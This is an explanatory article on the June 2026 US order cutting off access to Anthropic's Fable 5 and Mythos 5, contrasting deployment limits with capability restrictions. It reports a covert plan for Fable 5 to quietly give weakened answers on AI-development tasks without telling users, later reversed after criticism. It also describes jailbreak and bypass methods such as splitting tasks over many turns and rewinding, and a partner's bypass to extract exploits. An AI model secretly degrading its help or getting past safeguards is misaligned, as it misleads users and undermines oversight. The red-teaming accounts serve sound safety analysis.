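# Government limits on access to AI models: how they differ from capability restrictions, and how to measure their effect on development speed

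## What is a government limit on access to an AI model?

A government limit on access to an AI model is a rule on who may use the model, when, where, how much or for what purpose. It does not change the model's abilities. Such a rule is a deployment limit, because it applies when a developer puts a trained model to use. A capability restriction is a change to the model, or to the system around it, that stops the model from doing certain tasks for its users. A development limit governs what anyone may train or research, for instance by capping the computing power used for training.

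Deployment limits on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, became a practical matter in the United States in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading American developer, to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until the start of July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

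### The parts a government can act on

An AI model in service has several parts, and a government limit can apply to one of them and not the rest. Most people use a model through a website or an app that either works or doesn't, so a limit looks to them like an off switch. In June, a limit did have that effect.

The core of an AI model is its trained weights, billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. As safeguards, developers train the model to decline dangerous requests and add safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and outputs and block those they classify as dangerous.

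Customers reach the model through a website, an app, or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests. A client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that a company may be using a restricted model without anyone logging in, because internal tools or autonomous agents call it in the background. The developer uses the model too, often before release, in what is called internal deployment. Anthropic's protein designers, for instance, worked with Mythos 5 in-house.

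A developer can vary a model's safeguards and who has access to it without changing its weights. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners received it, for defensive work in cybersecurity.

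Whom a rule affects depends on what it covers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, put the weights of certain advanced models under export control in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone doesn't affect ordinary customers, because the weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers. It does apply to employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. The June 2026 order covered any access by a foreign national, so it applied to both customers and employees.

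### The path of a request

A developer hosts a model when it runs the weights on computers it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet, as with Fable 5.

A user types a question, or a program sends one through the API. The model usually also reads other material, such as uploaded files, web search results or stored notes from earlier conversations. Classifiers check all of this, not just the latest message, so text the user never typed can cause a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If the request passes, the model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The classifiers can still stop the answer partway through.

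Checking an answer while the model is still writing it involves a compromise. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic paper on an earlier system of this type, compared two classifier designs. One gives its verdict as a next-word prediction, like a language model. The other uses an added component called a value head to turn the text into a score. The next-word design performed better on both requests and answers, but the researchers chose the value head for answers because it made it simpler to show users the text as the model wrote it.

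A blocked request can be sent to another model instead of being refused, which is called fallback. Anthropic's own apps do this by default, sending blocked Fable 5 requests to a less capable Opus model and notifying the user. API customers have to configure fallback themselves; without it, their software receives a reply marked as stopped. At the launch in June, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

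The host also counts tokens for billing, and it can use the same count to cap use. The launch price was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a request with 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens cost 30 cents (20 for the input, 10 for the output). If a classifier cuts an answer off midway, Anthropic charges for the input and the part of the answer already sent.

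### Hosted models and published weights

All of that control comes from hosting. Every request passes through computers that the developer runs or supervises, so the developer can read, count or refuse it, or close the account behind it. Anthropic retains all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

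A host does not ask users for their nationality when they sign up. It collects an email address and an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), as the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, observed. A cheap virtual private network disguises a user's location, and an American can forward an answer to anyone abroad. The June shutdown affected more than the foreign nationals covered by the order because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot.

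When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer doesn't receive these users' requests, so it can't read or count them, and it has no accounts to close. Classifiers are separate programs, so they run only if the new operator installs them. A government can still forbid companies from publishing weights or regulate firms that run copies for paying customers, but it has no practical way to recall copies that people have already downloaded.

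### Four forms of deployment limit

The forms are easiest to see with an invented developer, Larch, which hosts a model for two million customers.

A gate limits access to approved users or delays release until after a review. For example, the government might let Larch serve its new model only to 200 listed hospitals and power companies, while everyone else stays on the old one. A real example is the American "trusted partner" programme, whose members get the most advanced models before the public does, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

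A rate limit, or throttle, caps the amount of use per unit of time. For example, Larch may serve anyone, but no customer may use more than five million tokens a day. Someone who asks for recipes will never reach the cap, while a firm that runs thousands of automated agents will reach it by mid-morning.

A suspension withdraws a model that customers are already using. Suppose Larch's model has been on sale for three months when the government orders its suspension one afternoon, and by evening no one can access it. Customers who have built the model into their own products suffer most, because they have had no time to prepare a replacement.

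A review window is a period before release in which a government may test a model. Suppose Larch, a developer, gives its finished model to a government laboratory on 1 March and plans to put it on sale on 31 March. If Larch may release the model on that date whatever the testers find, the window delays the release by at most a month. If Larch must wait for their consent, the window is also a gate. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The White House settled the testing framework in August but had not published it by the time of CBS News' September report, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

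One form of limit can turn into another. The suspension of Mythos 5 became a gate on 26 June, when the government approved the model's return for a set of US organisations. Tech Policy Press quotes the letter, in which Commerce dropped the licence requirement for the entities on an attached list and for their foreign staff.

### Ordered, requested and chosen limits

A customer who is denied access to a model cannot tell whether the government or the company imposed the limit. Companies sometimes restrict access on their own. In April 2026 Anthropic released an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Companies also set rate limits. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let many of its subscribers use no more than half of their weekly allowance on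 it for the first week.

The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The June letter to Anthropic, by contrast, was an order backed by export law.

A request can also come before an order. Rozenshtein relays an account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, that a trusted partner had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model. Sacks says the administration turned to export controls after Anthropic refused. Anthropic disputes that the flaw was serious.

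When a company agrees to a limit, outsiders have trouble telling whether the government requested it or ordered it. Two unnamed sources told CNBC in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists now need government approval, but she relied on the CNBC report, so the claim still rests on two anonymous sources. A better test than either side's wording is what happens to a company that refuses. Every American developer saw one example in June, so a developer's later agreement is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse.

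### Export licences, is-informed letters and deemed exports

The June order used legal tools that the US government had developed for goods, software and technical knowledge.

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. BIS issues these licences under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover, among other things, items with both civilian and military uses. The exporter must wait until BIS grants the licence. If BIS never does, the licence requirement has the same effect as a ban, though it is not formally one.

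An is-informed letter is a private notice from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security that tells one named company it needs an export licence. It takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and can cover previously uncontrolled items (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* therefore found that only the directive's reach was new, because no earlier letter had shut out every foreign national in the world.

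A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. The definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers technology and source code, the human-readable text of a program, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. The rule most often affects employers. If a Texas firm would need a licence to send certain designs to India, it also needs one to show them to an Indian engineer in its own office, according to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*.

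It is unsettled whether a conversation with a hosted model is an export of any kind. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. A Fable 5 user receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code, and a Harvard Law Review essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat that as a release of the model. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on a great many of its answers. The essay counters that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with effort, yet the regulations exempt object code.

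### Iteration speed

Iteration speed is the number of full cycles of idea, experiment, result and adoption that a developer completes per unit of time. A team that takes two weeks per cycle completes 26 cycles a year, but only 17 if each cycle takes three weeks.

Outsiders cannot count these cycles, so they usually use the interval between releases, a coarse measure because many cycles fit between two releases. The Beijing developer Moonshot AI has released a major model every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. It expects the interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power under a new US licensing rule, according to a person with knowledge of its operations cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This forecast comes from one unnamed source, and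 the rule limits access to chips, not to a model.

Iteration speed matters for deployment limits because developers now use their own models to build the next ones. Fable 5's classifiers block customers from a narrow set of tasks in frontier model development, including work on infrastructure for training across many machines and the design of AI chips. This is an indirect sign that models are useful for such work, since Anthropic would be unlikely to withhold the help otherwise.

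A limit on using a model also limits development if it applies to the developer's own staff, because they lose the model's help in their work. The June order partly did this, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Rozenshtein warned that even a control on the weights alone could lock out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the flaw. A limit that applies only to customers does not directly affect the developer's internal work.

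## How does a deployment limit differ from a capability restriction?

A deployment limit and a capability restriction can look identical to a customer. Someone who asked Fable 5 to write a software exploit on 10 June 2026 got no help because a classifier, which was a capability restriction, blocked the request. The same person got no help on 13 June because Anthropic had by then suspended the model under the Commerce Department's order, and that suspension was a deployment limit.

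### What developers build, what it will do, and who gets it

Rules on AI can act at three layers. Development limits restrict what developers build. Suppose a government caps the computing power for a single training run, and Larch, the invented developer from the previous section, would need more than that for its next model. Larch never builds the model, so nobody, including Larch, has its abilities.

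Capability restrictions narrow what a model will do. Larch might remove texts on nerve agents from the model's training data, train it to decline questions about nerve agents, or use a classifier to screen requests. People can still use the model, but it is less useful for some kinds of chemistry.

Deployment limits, such as Larch's hospital list or its daily token cap, apply to the finished system and leave it as it is.

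### A test for telling the last two apart

A deployment limit leaves approved users with the model's full ability, while a capability restriction does not. If Larch serves 200 listed hospitals and each can use everything the model can do, the list is a deployment limit. If the model doesn't answer questions about nerve agents even for those hospitals, Larch has also restricted a capability. A daily token cap is a deployment limit because every answer up to the cap comes from the full model.

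The test works best when applied to one task at a time. Fable 5 writes ordinary software at full strength but passes requests for exploits to a weaker model, so the same customer has the full model for only some tasks. This fallback is a capability restriction, though it can look like a deployment limit on a single request because a different model answers. At launch, no Fable 5 customer could get past the cybersecurity classifier by paying more or proving their identity. They needed admission to a separate product, Mythos 5.

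A single rule can be enforced as both a deployment limit and a capability restriction. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, which limits how they may use the model but doesn't change its abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes classifiers that enforce part of the same rule, on the reasoning that the developers most willing to break the terms would otherwise gain the most. Under the contract alone, a customer who breaks the rule still gets the answer but risks losing the account, whereas the classifier prevents the customer from getting Fable 5's answer.

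### How developers restrict a capability

Developers have four main methods. Filtering, unlearning and refusal training change the model's weights, while classifiers work outside them.

A developer can try to keep a dangerous ability out of a language model by filtering the text it learns from. The developer decides what counts as dangerous, such as laboratory protocols for growing a pathogen, and a program removes matching documents before training. If this works, the model's weights contain little of the ability for an attacker to recover. But the developer has to foresee the danger before an expensive training run, and a user can still paste the missing material into a conversation or let the model find it on the web.

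A capable model may also work out some of what the filter removed. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. The company had not explicitly trained its models for the task, yet they outperformed specialised protein models. The result suggests that filtering out a narrow list of dangerous documents could leave in place abilities that come from general scientific skill. It isn't a direct test of filtering, because Mythos 5 had presumably been trained on a good deal of biology.

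In unlearning, the developer takes a finished model and trains it further to do worse on examples of the knowledge to be removed, while also training it on ordinary material so that it keeps its other skills. This costs far less than a new training run. But a model's weights store related knowledge in overlapping ways, so removing knowledge thoroughly also damages related skills. A model that has lost how viruses infect cells, for example, is little use for vaccine research. A less thorough removal may only make the knowledge harder to reach, and further training can then bring it back.

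Anthropic has tried to reduce one of a model's abilities relative to the others. An ITPro headline quotes the company on its "efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning the cybersecurity skills of Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model. In Anthropic's later safeguard tests, an automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of hacking tasks. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so the figure measures how often the attacker got past the safeguards and gives little evidence of whether the skills had shrunk.

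Refusal training changes a model's behavior but leaves its knowledge and abilities in place. After the main training run, the developer gives the model many requests and rewards it for declining the dangerous ones and answering the rest. For its risk tests, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5 with the refusals removed, and it expects that version's dangerous abilities to be broadly similar to those of the finished model.

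Refusal training holds up well against plain requests but less well against a persistent attacker. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 single harmful prompts in seven languages, without the extra safeguards of Fable 5, and judged 97.09% of the responses harmless. The model wrongly refused only 0.03% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. In the hacking test, the attacker was an AI model that had up to 400 turns to split a task into innocent-looking pieces and could rewind whenever it was blocked. Opus 4.6 has no classifier that blocks cybersecurity requests, so it relied mostly on its training to refuse, and the attacker completed most of the tasks.

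Classifiers take the decision to answer or block a request away from the main model. Anthropic uses a two-stage system for cybersecurity. A probe, which is a small calculation on the numbers the main model produces internally as it processes text, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a second language model trained as a classifier, and the system combines both results to determine whether to block the request. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the current system, which Anthropic introduced earlier in 2026, catches bad prompts more reliably and at a much lower cost. The saving makes sense because the second model reads only the traffic the probe flags.

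Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, then added attacks that its automated red-teamers had generated to find weaknesses in its own systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because those allow large-scale abuse.

### One model in two configurations

Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 shows how much ability a capability restriction removes, because Anthropic measured the same weights with and without it. In one test, a model had to turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.8, the model that answers when Fable 5's classifiers fire, succeeded in 8.8%.

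The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a benchmark built from 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. They took 27 turns on average, so Fable 5 had often been working for a while before they blocked it. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives an attacker no advantage over Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. It also says that Fable 5 performs as well as Mythos 5 in sessions where nothing triggers the classifiers.

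Those measurements involved no attempt to evade the safeguards. The evidence on evasion is mostly favourable to the classifiers, with exceptions:

- The automated attacker that completed 73% of the hacking tasks with Opus 4.7 completed 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.
- A public competition drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks most or all of the forbidden tasks at once. Two participants found jailbreaks for single tasks.
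- Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, exploited a Firefox flaw with a custom set-up that took five days to adapt to the launch version of the safeguards.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a jailbreak for single questions within hours. After about two more days it could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task done, though it could not reliably get a complete long one.

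The AISI result deserves the most weight, because its staff are independent of Anthropic and attacked the version that went on sale. The competition tested the defence less severely than its size suggests. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind a similar set of safeguards, had no API access to automate their attempts, and, as Anthropic acknowledges, couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, a fairly modest claim for safeguards on a model this capable.

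### The safety margin

A classifier has to set a cutoff among requests that differ by degree. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They also block high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which professional security testers do every day. They allow most low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, but still block a large fraction. Benign uses, such as debugging, should pass.

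Anthropic keeps a wide safety margin by blocking requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request that looks a bit more innocent than usual is still blocked. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a weak jailbreak may unlock only harmless content that Anthropic had blocked out of caution.

Suppose Larch's classifier scores every request from 0 to 100 for danger, and 20 of the 10,000 cybersecurity requests it receives in a day are dangerous. If Larch blocks everything above 80, it stops 16 of the 20, along with 100 harmless requests. If it blocks everything above 50, it stops 19 of the 20, along with 1,000 harmless requests. Stopping three more dangerous requests therefore blocks 900 more harmless ones, because harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones and many resemble them. The difference often lies in who is asking and why, which the text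 of a request may not reveal.

The same problem is worse in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from the toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because, it says, waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In the days after the release, an Understanding AI writer who asked "What is protein?" was switched to the weaker model.

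Standard tests can miss this loss. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects through the API, although its safeguards triggered in up to 5% of sessions. These figures don't contradict each other, because they use different units and cover different requests. But a count of refusals would probably leave out customers who received a weaker model's answer, since they were not refused.

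Developers can reduce false alarms by loosening the classifier's threshold for blocking, which lets more dangerous requests through, or by making it better at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. In August Anthropic tried the second approach for biology. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on dangerous material but gave no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better accuracy rather than a looser threshold.

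Cybersecurity restrictions have both tightened and loosened. The classifier that Anthropic added to end the June suspension flagged more harmless coding requests, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained that coding had become more restricted. Some users of Fable 5.1, the successor released on 1 September, saw roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. Part of that drop reflects a policy change. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 lets everyone search for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks searches in compiled programs, which are more often an attacker's technique.

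### Fable 5's limits on help with AI research

One of Fable 5's restrictions limits help with frontier model development, so it bears directly on how fast other companies can develop AI. Anthropic disclosed this restriction on page 13 of the system card but did not mention it in the 9 June launch post, which listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as the areas its new classifiers covered. Under the first version of the restriction, Fable 5 would give weakened help with requests about frontier model development without telling the user.

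The newsletter writer Zvi preserved the original passage in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on these requests instead of falling back to another model. Its methods would include rewriting the user's prompt and applying steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Customers would have received a normal-looking answer under the name of the model they were paying for.

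Anthropic gave the pace of AI development as its reason. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a passage in which the company worried about speeding up other developers whose systems could pose similar risks with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how severe the danger was.

Critics objected to the restriction and even more to its secrecy. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the plan "appalling" and argued that a model which becomes less intelligent without notice is misaligned. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Others feared it would harm academic researchers who benchmark models or study AI in the public interest. Fortune (2026) summarized the complaint as a basic expectation that a tool should either do what its user asks or tell the user that it won't. According to the Center for AI Safety's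 *AISN #75*, some critics also suggested that Anthropic wanted to keep its models from helping its competitors.

The objection to secrecy is stronger than the suspicion about motive. If a team debugging its training software gets poor advice, it needs to know whether the model has reached its limit or been deliberately weakened. When the weakening is hidden, the team can't tell, and it has reason to doubt even the answers to requests that Anthropic never meant to restrict. The motive is harder to establish, because a company could build this restriction out of fear of a reckless race or fear of its rivals.

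Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, a day after the launch. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other areas, and API customers would be told why a request was refused. Willison (2026), a blogger who follows language models, reproduced the company's apology and its explanation. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and produce very few false alarms. The company had chosen a hidden one to launch quickly, and called that "the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

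The change made the restriction visible but did not remove it. The restriction has probably had only a modest effect on other developers so far. A blocked engineer still gets an answer from Opus 4.8 and can turn to other companies' models, so they lose only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best option on a narrow set of tasks. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its own research staff, and that it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. If the unrestricted model did not double Anthropic's speed, losing part of its help is unlikely to halve a rival's. As models take over more of the research, the same restriction would slow rivals more.

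Anthropic's own staff kept access to the full model. For instance, they used Mythos 5 to investigate a new way of steering a model and to strengthen a system for running evaluations. A developer that restricts a capability only for its customers can therefore slow others without slowing its own work.

### The two kinds compared

The differences depend partly on where a capability restriction sits, so the table separates changes to the weights from classifiers.

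| | Deployment limit | Capability restriction in the weights | Capability restriction by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Quick: the host reopens accounts or raises a cap | Slow: undoing a filter takes new training on the missing data, and undoing the other methods takes further training | Quick to loosen, but weeks of work to make more precise |
| Who bears the cost | People without approval, on every task, or heavy users under a rate limit | All users, on the restricted subject and often on related ones | Users whose requests fall in or near the blocked area, including harmless ones |
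| If a thief copies the weights | No protection | Good filtering still helps; further training can undo refusals and may undo unlearning | No protection, because the thief can run the model without the classifier |
| If someone gets round it | The person has the full model | A jailbreak past refusals exposes the ability; after good filtering there is less to expose | The person gains anything from one borderline task to a whole class of dangerous ones |
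| Internal deployment | Untouched, unless the rule covers staff | Affected, unless the developer keeps an unrestricted version | Untouched, if staff use the model without the classifier |

Deployment limits and classifiers both depend on the developer's control of the servers, so someone who steals the model's weights can get around both. On biology, Anthropic judged that a sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unrestricted abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority.

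Bypassing a capability restriction matters less when the ability is already common. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity measures how much a jailbreak adds to the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could would have scored as severe. Today the same output scores zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By the same logic, a capability restriction loses its value as other widely available models catch up, but it still hinders harmless users.

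Deployment limits and capability restrictions also affect a company's speed differently. A deployment limit denies the people it excludes all of a model's help, even with harmless tasks. A capability restriction such as a classifier blocks help with only a few subjects, so a software firm might barely notice Fable 5's biology safeguards, while a drug company could not use the model for its main work.

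### Trusted access

Many systems now combine capability restrictions with limits on who has access. In a trusted-access programme, the developer restricts a capability for the general public and lifts the restriction for users it has vetted. Vetting gives the developer information about users that a classifier can't get from the text of a request. For example, a request to develop an exploit reads much the same from a licensed tester as from a criminal, so Anthropic blocks both under its cybersecurity rules until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

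The programmes lift safeguards one subject at a time. Under its launch plan, Anthropic gave its cybersecurity partners Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, and promised selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place. It announced no such programme for AI development. An approved biologist would therefore have access to the model's full ability in biology but not in hacking. OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

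By September Anthropic had made part of this a standing arrangement. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again have identical weights, and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic said at launch that a similar programme for cybersecurity would soon include the model. It also sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review. Every customer on the Enterprise plan can use this product, so they benefit from the stronger model on one defensive task without having direct access to it.

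Vetting has to happen outside the conversation, because a model cannot reliably check credentials. In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. A programme that checks identity and purpose before opening an account avoids that weakness but delays legitimate applicants. If the vetting fails, the wrong person gets the restricted ability without needing a jailbreak.

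## What happened when the US ordered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed a deployment limit by barring foreign nationals from using either model, and that evening Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department lifted its controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had built a stricter safeguard classifier, which is a capability restriction.

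### From release to shutdown

News accounts often use "Mythos" for both April's Mythos Preview and the newer Mythos 5. The June dispute was about Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government then learned of their report. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq (2026), cites public reporting that a US company had warned senior officials about the bypass. The company was concerned that the bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking skills, including finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits.

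Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Bloomberg saw a copy, and Business Standard carried its report. Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting the models to any destination or to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners inside the United States (deemed exports). He threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but he did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

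### Why Americans lost access too

The order left Americans free to use both models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, says it forced Anthropic to disable them worldwide. That accurately describes the order's practical effect but goes further than Lutnick's wording.

An individually validated licence covers a particular export by a particular exporter, so Anthropic would have needed one even to serve a single customer in Lyon. It could not apply on behalf of millions of people whose nationality it did not know. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French engineer in Chicago. Anthropic risked prosecution if it served even one foreign user by mistake, but would lose only revenue and goodwill by cutting off an American. The order was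 already in force, and only a total shutdown clearly complied with it.

The extent of the shutdown therefore depended on Anthropic's sign-up system as well as on the order. A host that had already checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving the American ones. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such controls. These checks would make a future order less disruptive in the US, which might also make one easier to issue.

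Anthropic's other models stayed available. A customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8, so the loss was the difference between the two models.

### The return in stages

Anthropic's representatives met virtually with US officials after the shutdown, and its technical staff met officials at Commerce on Monday 15 June. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick. Its unnamed sources said that chief executive Dario Amodei took a hands-off role and that this reduced friction. Relations were already poor because the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over the military use of its models.

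Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Bove, the trusted partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in June.

The second letter did not mention Fable 5. For four days, approved users could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 stayed off the market. This is consistent with a concern about who the users were. The government knew who was using Mythos 5, but if a bypass could turn Fable 5 into something like Mythos 5, anyone with a Fable 5 account might get the unrestricted model.

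The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own apps and platform the next day and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services as quickly as possible. The length of the cutoff depends on the model and the user, though reports often describe it as two weeks.

| Who lost access on 12 June | Model | When the bar ended | Days |
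|---|---|---|---|
| General customers | Fable 5 | 1 July, when service resumed | 19 |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Fable 5 | 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls | 18 |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Mythos 5 | 26 June, under the second letter | 14 |
| Approved US partners | Mythos 5 | 26 June, under the second letter | 14 |

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when customers lost access, so few of them can have built much on it. The loss of staff access matters more for studying development speed, because it happened inside the company that develops the models.

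Other Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5. On 30 June, with the export controls gone, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on giving the model to more partners in the United States and abroad. The government evidently still had a say in who got Mythos 5 after its legal order ended.

### Recklessness or a routine finding

The administration's public case was mostly about Anthropic's conduct. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". The official, whom the article's summary does not name, said that Anthropic's reaction to concerns about Fable 5 had led to the controls and damaged the government's trust. This fits David Sacks's account that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. According to Bove, Politico also reported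 that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

Anthropic described the same events as a misunderstanding. On the day of the order, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, and that it had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The warning that reportedly reached senior officials was much more serious, because it concerned previously unknown flaws.

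Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the report's single exploit demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the exploit. Since Moonshot AI is a Chinese developer, blocking foreign access to Fable 5 could not have kept these results from China.

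This is good evidence that what Amazon's researchers obtained was not dangerous in itself, but weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because it may have been able to unlock more than they obtained. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos models, but most of the public detail about the finding comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in restoring access. An official who heard about the bypass on 11 June could not have known how much it could unlock. That uncertainty is a better reason for a short pause while someone checks than for a ban with no end date and no stated grounds.

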